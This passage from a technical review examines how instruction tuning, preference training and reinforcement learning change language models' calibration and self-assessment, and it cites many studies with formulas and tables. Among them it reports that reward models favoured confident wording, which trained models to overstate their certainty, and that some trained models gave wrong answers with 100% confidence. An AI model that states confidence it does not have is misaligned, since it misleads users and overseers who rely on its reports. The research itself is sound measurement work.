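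The battery's remaining task comes closer to a forecast, because the model chooses beforehand whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had high withdraw deltas, but they answered directly on 71 of the 72 questions. Cacioli takes this as a sign that they monitor their answers but don't adjust their strategy in advance.

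However, a hint earns at most half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever it expects a better than even chance of success. GPT-5.4's score implies that it got about 84% of the questions right, and taking hints on exactly the questions it got wrong would have added only about 8 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 took a hint on about 14% of the questions, which Cacioli counts in its favour, but it scored lower than both. Answering nearly every question may be the sensible choice for a strong model, so the task can't show whether such a model would recognize a question it couldn't answer.

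### Differences between companies

The company that trained a model often seems to matter as much as the model's general capability. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they’re going to say?*, an earlier report on the Delegate Game, Claude models made better use of their confidence than their general capability would suggest, and Gemini models made worse use of it. GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. Cacioli's results look similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked highest by withdraw delta, and several Gemini models were near zero. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, Claude was also the only family that improved with capability.

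These similarities don't establish that Claude models assess their own abilities better. Opus 4.1 did poorly in Ackerman's later tests, and most Claude models trailed several competitors in AUROC on the coding tasks. A general tendency to answer or hold back could also affect both the Delegate Game and the withdraw delta. But this tendency differs within families too. In the earlier report, Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much and Gemini 2.5 Flash too little.

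Ackerman and Cacioli both suggest that the later stages of training may explain the differences. Cacioli specifically mentions preference training, which rewards models for sounding confident or cautious. Neither study can test this, because the companies don't release versions of these models from before and after each stage.

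## What do instruction tuning and preference training change?

Companies rarely publish results for the same model before and after post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a well-known exception. Its calibration plots show that the base model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its actual success rates, and that they matched clearly less well after post-training.

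These plots measure the calibration of the probabilities a model assigns to answer options it can already see. People often cite them as evidence that preference training damages a model's knowledge of its own limits, but they show something narrower, because the model could still have been just as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones after preference training.

### The temperature repair

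Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier, in a quick experiment with a version of their models trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed it on three different evaluations by adjusting one number, the temperature $T$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and $T = 2.5$ worked for all three evaluations.

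With two options, the formula divides the log-odds by $T$. A probability of 0.99 has log-odds of $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60$. Dividing by $T = 2.5$ gives 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. Similarly, 0.90 becomes 0.71 and 0.60 becomes 0.54. The order of the probabilities stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. If preference training had also made the ranking worse, dividing by $T$ would not fix it.

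With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% on one question, and 60%, 40%, 0% and 0% on another. At $T = 2.5$, its confidence in the top option becomes 42% on the first question and 54% on the second. The top option on each question stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports large expected calibration errors (ECE), of 14% to 20%, in preference-trained models. It also describes a point beyond which fine-tuning a model for better performance worsens its calibration.

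### Why reward training sharpens probabilities

Preference training usually rewards a model for good responses and penalizes it for moving too far from where it started. In its standard form, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a question, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is that probability before this stage of training, and $r(y)$ is the reward. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

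$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on $\pi$. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. For two answers $a$ and $b$, this means

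$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose a model gives $a$ a probability of 70% and $b$ a probability of 30%, and the reward for $a$ is one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-odds of $a$ rise from 0.85 to 2.85, and its probability rises to 95%. With $\beta = 0.25$, its probability rises to 99%. If the model's preferred answer was right on 70% of such questions before training, it is still right on 70% of them, but the model's probability for that answer is now much higher than 70%.

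A single temperature may have worked so well because the reward mostly favours answers that the model already found likely. In the special case $r(y) = c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, with $c > 0$, $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+c/\beta}$, which is the original model at a lower temperature. If $1 + c/\beta$ is 2.5, setting $T = 2.5$ reverses the change exactly. Consistent with this, Kadavath and colleagues mention that on tests of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a basic language model at a lower temperature.

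Real rewards also depend on tone, length and safety, which can favour some answers over others in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot reverse. Training stops before it reaches $\pi^*$, so the derivation gives the direction of the change but not its size.

### Why base models are calibrated on free-form answers

Pretraining has no such reward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why pretraining should produce calibrated models even when the answers are free text, and tests it on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

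The researchers measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question. Another language model shortened each answer and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. For most mathematics questions, the researchers compared the final results directly. The tested model's confidence is the share of its answers in the largest group, and the outcome is whether that group's answer is right.

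The theory starts from the pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every answer in its favourite group by $e^\tau$ and rescale the rest, which would change its average loss by

$$\log(0.3 + 0.7e^\tau) - 0.6\,\tau.$$

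At $\tau = 0$, the slope of this expression is confidence minus accuracy, or $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. The slope is positive, so a slightly negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. The reduction is largest, about 0.023, when confidence has fallen to 60%. If confidence already equals accuracy, the slope is zero and no adjustment of this kind helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its loss.

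Nakkiran and colleagues then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. But a model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word. Before it starts writing, it therefore needs some estimate of which answer it will give. The theory predicts calibration only when the model can make this estimate.

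If a base model is calibrated, the probability that it will give its most likely answer is also the probability that this answer is right. That makes the probability close to a forecast made in advance, but the theory doesn't imply that the model could state it if a user asked.

The experiments covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models on trivia, hard factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered with a short phrase or a sentence, including models with under 1 billion parameters, and their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger base models were better calibrated. Small models may have more trouble with the lettered format than with spreading their free-form answers appropriately. This kind of calibration doesn't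 require much knowledge, because a model that is right on only a tenth of the questions can still be well calibrated if it varies its answers enough.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To see which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version after further training with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. However, the comparison covers only one base model and its descendants, and although the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, it doesn't prove that DPO must destroy it.

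Instruction tuning can also worsen calibration. Vicuna, a 33-billion-parameter version of Llama fine-tuned on conversations, had an average confidence of 76% on MMLU but answered 59% of the questions correctly. The original Llama's average confidence and accuracy were both 58%.

Base models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics questions when they reasoned before answering. They were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself wasn't the problem. To test whether calibration depends on a model being able to predict its own answer, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's final answer straight from the question. The add-ons predicted poorly in the cases where the model would reason first, which were also the cases where calibration was poor.

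After reasoning, the base models were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the answers agreed with it. Part of this underconfidence comes from scoring the most common answer rather than a single attempt. If 60% of the attempts reach the right answer, 60% is a good forecast for one attempt. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

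### Lost ranking

Preference training can also make a model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Base and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained further with RLHF. They sampled twelve answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. In one condition, all twelve answers came from a single wording of the question. In another, they came from six wordings, with two answers to each. The results are AUROCs, which measure how well the uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones, although the paper describes them as calibration.

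| Questions | Model | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

With one wording per question, the chat model's AUROC was 0.08 lower than the base model's on one set of questions and 0.10 lower on the other. Rephrasing the questions barely helped the base model but improved the chat model's AUROC enough to close about half of the gap. The chat model was evidently more sensitive to wording, so its answers to a single wording were a poor measure of its confidence.

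Some of the remaining gap may come from sharpening. If a model gives its most likely answer 99% of the time on one question and 99.9% on another, twelve sampled answers will all match 89% and 99% of the time. The samples usually won't distinguish the two questions, although the token probabilities still could. Cox and colleagues also sampled the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens their answers further. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in accuracy between the two models, so it can't show exactly how much information about correctness the chat model lost.

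### Stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is, as a percentage, may give a better estimate of whether its answer is correct than its token probabilities do. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested preference-trained models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. But the paper compares these two measures only in models that had already gone through preference training, so it doesn't show whether the training made stated confidence less calibrated.

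It also doesn't hold for every newer model. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's comparison, described earlier, stated confidence on a hard test was far above both token confidence and accuracy.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence in their own answers. It traced this to reward models, which gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of how good the answers were.

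The sharpening formula shows what such a bias can do. Suppose a model can write either "90%" or "60%" after an answer. Before training, it writes "90%" after half of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. If the extra reward for "90%" multiplies the odds of writing it by 10 on every question, the model writes it after 91% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.60. If it multiplies the odds by 100, the figures are 99% and 96%, and the AUROC is 0.51. A preference for confident wording can damage the ranking as well as the level of confidence, because nearly all the answers end up with the same number and adjusting that number afterwards can't restore the differences between them.

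Leng and colleagues reduced the calibration error by changing the reward, so overconfidence of this kind isn't an unavoidable result of preference training.

The chat format may also account for some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. This would raise a model's confidence after it answers, but it can't affect a forecast made before there is an answer.

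### Teaching a model new facts

Most of this evidence concerns answers, but Fu and colleagues also measured how further training affects forecasts made before answering. They fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and their correct answers, then asked the models again whether they could answer each question correctly. As before, Fu and colleagues calculated the forecast from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

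| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

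Accuracy rose in all seven models, while AUROC fell in six. The two smallest were already close to chance, so their AUROC could not fall much. The 3B model lost nearly all of its ability to rank the questions, and this happened again in a second experiment, where its AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.519. The 7B model's AUROC fell much more in the second experiment than in the first, from 0.735 to 0.592, while the 14B model's again rose slightly. After the training, the 3B model answered "no" for 80% of the questions it got right, while the 32B model answered "yes" for 80% of those it got wrong.

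Fu and colleagues interpret this as a judgement that hasn't kept up with the model's new knowledge. This may explain part of the drop in the 3B model, but probably not all of it. If the training had turned a random 12% of all questions from wrong to right and left every forecast unchanged, AUROC would have fallen from 0.739 to about 0.68. Some questions probably also went from right to wrong, which would lower it further. Still, a fall to 0.52 suggests that the training changed the forecasts themselves.

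A separate experiment with the 7B model supports this. After the model was trained on 5,000 trivia questions, its accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but its accuracy on new questions fell from 67% to 55%. It now predicted that it could answer almost every question, and the AUROC of its forecasts on new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519. The AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.730 to 0.541, and that of its stated confidence was 0.48 or 0.53, depending on the scale used.

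This training used the same kind of loss as pretraining, which should favour calibration according to Nakkiran and colleagues. But the model was trained on the same 5,000 questions five times. Nakkiran and colleagues note that image classifiers often become overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on unseen data has started to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop before that point. Repeated training on a small set of facts may cause overconfidence in the same way.

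Fu and colleagues came closer to isolating the lag by teaching a model three batches of facts in turn. They trained an add-on to judge which questions the model could answer after the first batch, then kept it fixed for the other two. Its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while the share of wrongly answered questions that it judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. An add-on retrained after each batch kept an AUROC of about 0.80, and by the third batch it judged only 20% of the wrongly answered questions answerable. The outdated add-on could therefore still rank questions fairly well, but it greatly overestimated how many the model could answer.

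### Telling the kinds of damage apart

Confidence that is too high or too low overall is the easiest damage to repair, since a modest sample of graded answers is enough to fit a temperature that corrects it. If the model no longer gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, fixing that requires new training or additional information, such as answers to several wordings of the question. If the model's self-assessment lags behind changes in its knowledge, it needs to be checked again after every update, even if the previous version passed.

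It is hard to tell which of these problems affect current commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They want developers to publish calibration routinely, and they consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences equally. But that property makes AUROC useful for diagnosis. If calibration gets worse after a training stage while AUROC stays the same on the same questions, the training has probably distorted the level of confidence, and the information needed to correct it is still there.

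## What does reinforcement learning for correct answers do to confidence?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is easier to study than preference training, because researchers can take an open model, train it on problems with known answers and test it before and after. A checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there is no reward model that might score confident wording higher.

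### Why a reward for correct answers sharpens a model

This training gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence therefore scores the same as one given with 30%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this objective makes confident errors less likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds that the reward encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0.

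The reward does act directly on the probabilities of the answers themselves. Take a group of questions that a model can't tell apart. It has two candidate answers to each, and gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The model is calibrated, so the first answer is right on 60% of the questions and the second on the other 40%. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If the model instead gives the first answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

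$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p,$$

which keeps rising until $p = 1$. The pretraining loss on the same questions, $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, is lowest at $p = 0.6$. With enough reward training, the model always gives the first answer. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, but all its sampled answers now agree, which suggests a confidence of 100%.

Sharpening can also stop confidence from ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose half the questions are of this kind, and on the other half the model splits its answers 90% to 10% and is again calibrated. Before training, agreement among its samples predicts whether its most common answer is right with an AUROC of 0.70. After training, agreement is 100% on every question, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

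The formula in the previous section included a penalty, $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. Damani and colleagues leave this penalty out, as many RLVR researchers do. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, go further and claim that, unless training also rewards variety, an optimal model gives only one response to each question. This is slightly too strong, because a model earns the maximum reward as long as it gives wrong responses zero probability, even if it divides its probability among several correct ones. Such certainty would be justified on the training questions. The model becomes overconfident when it is equally certain on new questions, as Ma and colleagues also argue.

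This mechanism should raise token probabilities and agreement between samples. Its effect on stated confidence, which most of the available measurements cover, is harder to predict. Ordinary RLVR usually doesn't require models to give a confidence number during training, so any change in that number is a side effect.

### Rising confidence on competition mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on the DeepScaler set of mathematics problems. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR method that samples several attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model then made eight attempts at each problem in AIME24, the 2024 problems from an American mathematics competition.

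During training, the model's average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. These are probably stated confidences, because the paper's token-based measure multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in a response, which would give a far lower figure for a long solution.

To measure overconfidence, Ma and colleagues use positive calibration error (PCE). It is calculated like expected calibration error (ECE), but it counts only the groups in which average confidence $c_k$ exceeds accuracy $a_k$:

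$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{k:\,c_k > a_k} w_k\,(c_k - a_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the group's share of all answers. For the ten invented tasks in the first section, PCE is 0.24 and ECE is 0.26, because PCE leaves out the group whose forecasts were too low.

PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues introduced the measure because better accuracy alone can lower ECE, but it can also lower PCE. The increase is therefore more telling, since training improved accuracy. Confidence rose by about 10 percentage points and PCE by 5, so the extra successes probably offset about half of the extra confidence.

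However, AIME24 has only 30 problems, and eight attempts at the same problem are far from independent. If the model went from always solving one or two problems to never solving them, that alone could change PCE by about 0.05. The rise in average confidence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which answers were right.

### Better calibration on familiar tasks, worse on others

Damani and colleagues ran larger tests, using ordinary RLVR as the baseline for a method that also rewards calibration. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B separately on two datasets. The first was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The second dataset was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers from Big-Math.

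The models stated their confidence after answering. Each table cell gives the values before and after training. "Other tasks" covers six question sets for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
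| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Other tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in these results it did so only on kinds of task not used in training. On the kind of task used in training, ECE and the Brier score both improved because accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points.

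Training for correct answers didn't make the models' confidence more accurate. Accuracy plus ECE gives an upper limit on mean confidence, and on HotpotQA that limit rose from 93% to 100% after training. A model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its failure rate and an AUROC of 0.5. The scores of the model trained on HotpotQA match this to two decimals, on HotpotQA and the other tasks. It was almost certain of its answers on every task, so its calibration improved where training had made it more accurate and got worse where it hadn't.

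The HotpotQA model remained this confident even when missing paragraphs gave it good reason for doubt. It got 46% right on a separate test set with the same mix as the training questions, two-thirds of which lacked at least one of the two paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.54. When asked a question from SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual benchmark, about who received an oceanography award in 2018, the trained model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The base model was also wrong, with 95% confidence, so training made the existing overconfidence worse on this question.

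Part of the difference may come from how Damani and colleagues asked for the confidence. They told the base model to analyse its confidence and then state a number. They gave the trained model no such instruction, but added a sentence after its answer for it to complete with a number from 0 to 100. When they told the trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. This prompt was more detailed than the base model's, so the comparison is still uneven, but it suggests that much of the apparent damage on unfamiliar tasks depends on the prompt.

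When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 16% to 62%, and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38. On the other tasks, ECE stayed at 0.48 and AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53.

### When every answer gets 100%

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *CALIBER*. They taught two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence in a fixed format, then trained a copy of each on mathematics problems with an ordinary correctness reward. BigMathDigits is their held-out mathematics test, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA covers general knowledge. The confidence column again gives the upper limit on mean confidence, calculated from accuracy and ECE.

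| Model | Test | Accuracy | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BigMathDigits | 76.1% → 78.9% | 96.9% → 100% | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| 7B | GPQA | 35.7% → 38.6% | 77.6% → 99.5% | 0.584 → 0.503 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 62.9% → 64.5% | 90.5% → 96.2% | 0.763 → 0.674 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 5.1% → 4.9% | 77.1% → 83.8% | 0.592 → 0.627 |
| 30B | BigMathDigits | 75.1% → 83.3% | 88.8% → 99.5% | 0.609 → 0.528 |
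| 30B | GPQA | 54.0% → 59.9% | 78.8% → 99.9% | 0.626 → 0.503 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 52.6% → 57.4% | 82.4% → 99.2% | 0.597 → 0.509 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 3.6% → 5.1% | 92.3% → 99.3% | 0.583 → 0.506 |

Before training, both models stated lower confidence on GPQA than on mathematics, though not low enough to match their accuracy. After training, they stated near-certainty on both. On mathematics, the 7B model's AUROC fell to chance level while its ECE barely moved, from 0.208 to 0.211, so ECE alone would not have revealed the decline.

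AUROC fell close to 0.5 wherever confidence came within one percentage point of 100%, because nearly all the answers were then tied. The 7B model kept some ability to rank its answers on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the two tests where its confidence stayed clearly below 100%. The small rise in AUROC on SimpleQA is uncertain, since only about 5% of the answers were right. Ranking therefore seems to get worse mainly because stated confidence reaches the top of the scale.

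Finlay and colleagues saved each model every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best combination of ECE and AUROC on the mathematics test, which should have made the damage look smaller, if anything.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also trained models on mathematics and found the same problem in two of three: their confidence became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.58 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.61 to 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On other kinds of questions, the Llama model's ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.53. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 40%, which accounts for more than half of this rise.

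A model that states 100% confidence in every answer can still have information about its errors. For Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. For Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0.60 and 0.45 on mathematics but 0.51 and 0.50 on other tasks, so token probabilities don't always help. Neither paper reports the same measure for the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of this information the training removed.

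### Three more tests of Qwen3-8B

Three groups besides Ma and colleagues applied ordinary RLVR to Qwen3-8B, a newer model that could already write long chains of reasoning. Damani and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, and Lee and Lee trained it on mathematics problems. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained the model on mathematics and tested it on 16 benchmarks, half of them mathematical.

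| Study | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Damani and colleagues | Other tasks | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Lee and Lee | Other tasks | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
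| Wang and colleagues | Other tasks | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

The effect on ranking is inconsistent. In Lee and Lee's experiment, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on mathematics but fell on other tasks, while Wang and colleagues found almost no change on either. Before training, the model's AUROC on mathematics was already 0.72 in Wang and colleagues' study, so the choice of prompt and test problems can affect AUROC as much as training does. Lee and Lee's gain may therefore partly reflect an unusually low starting measurement.

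The effect on confidence is more consistent. The upper limit on mean confidence rose by 1 to 10 points in all six rows, to between 94% and 99%. ECE on other tasks rose in all three studies, though by only 0.01 in the study where accuracy on those tasks also improved.

Qwen3-8B had little room to become more confident. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before training the models themselves. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and it gave high confidence to wrong answers too. In models that have already been through a developer's later training stages, further RLVR seems to add a few points to existing overconfidence.

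### Agreement and forecasts made in advance

None of these studies reports how well agreement among sampled answers predicted success before and after RLVR, which would be the most direct test of the mechanism. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after RLVR, but they didn't test a model before and after it. So the fall from a useful 60% to an uninformative 100% in the invented example is still a prediction.

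The experiments also used small open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and fairly short training. Damani and colleagues went through their training questions once, and Finlay and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps. Companies may train their models for far longer and combine RLVR with other methods, so the size of the effect in commercial models could be quite different.

In these studies, models trained with ordinary RLVR state their confidence after answering, except perhaps in the study by Ma and colleagues. Finlay and colleagues also study forecasts made before reasoning, but for ordinary RLVR they report only confidence stated afterwards.

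Training could even make in-advance forecasts underconfident. In the example of the two answers, training raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 52% to 60%. A model that correctly forecast 52% before training and didn't change its forecast would then be underconfident by 8 points, even though the agreement among its answers would make it look certain.

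## Are reasoning models better judges of the answers they have just given?

In the controlled experiments, RLVR pushed stated confidence towards 100%. But released reasoning models often look better calibrated than chat models built from the same pretrained model. Both results can hold because a released reasoning model differs from the chat model in more than a round of reinforcement learning, and because it thinks at length before stating its confidence.

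*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. The models came from four families and had about 32 billion parameters each. The researchers tested them on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions, and the other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The prompt told every model to reason its way to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer and choose one of ten phrases from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a tenth of the probability range. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence on their own, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their reasoning to make them do so.

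Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. That count is right for the Brier score and AUROC, but it drops to 32 if ECE is included, because R1-Distill had a slightly worse ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart on the mathematics in MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The published tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode on all six datasets, including accuracy to three decimals, so one set is probably a copying error. Without these two models, the reasoning model did better on every measure in 20 of the remaining 24 combinations.

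On the harder tests, the reasoning models were also more accurate, and higher accuracy tends to improve all of these scores. The factual questions allow a fairer comparison because accuracy on them hardly rose and often fell.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
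| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

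The clearest case is GLM-Z1, which was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but had better calibration and ranking. Mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, and this limit fell from 89% for GLM-4 to 78% for GLM-Z1. The limit fell in all six rows, whereas RLVR usually raised it in the controlled experiments. Qwen2.5 gave one of the top two confidence levels to more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers. R1-Distill used more of the scale, though it rarely went below 55%.

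### Calibration and ranking

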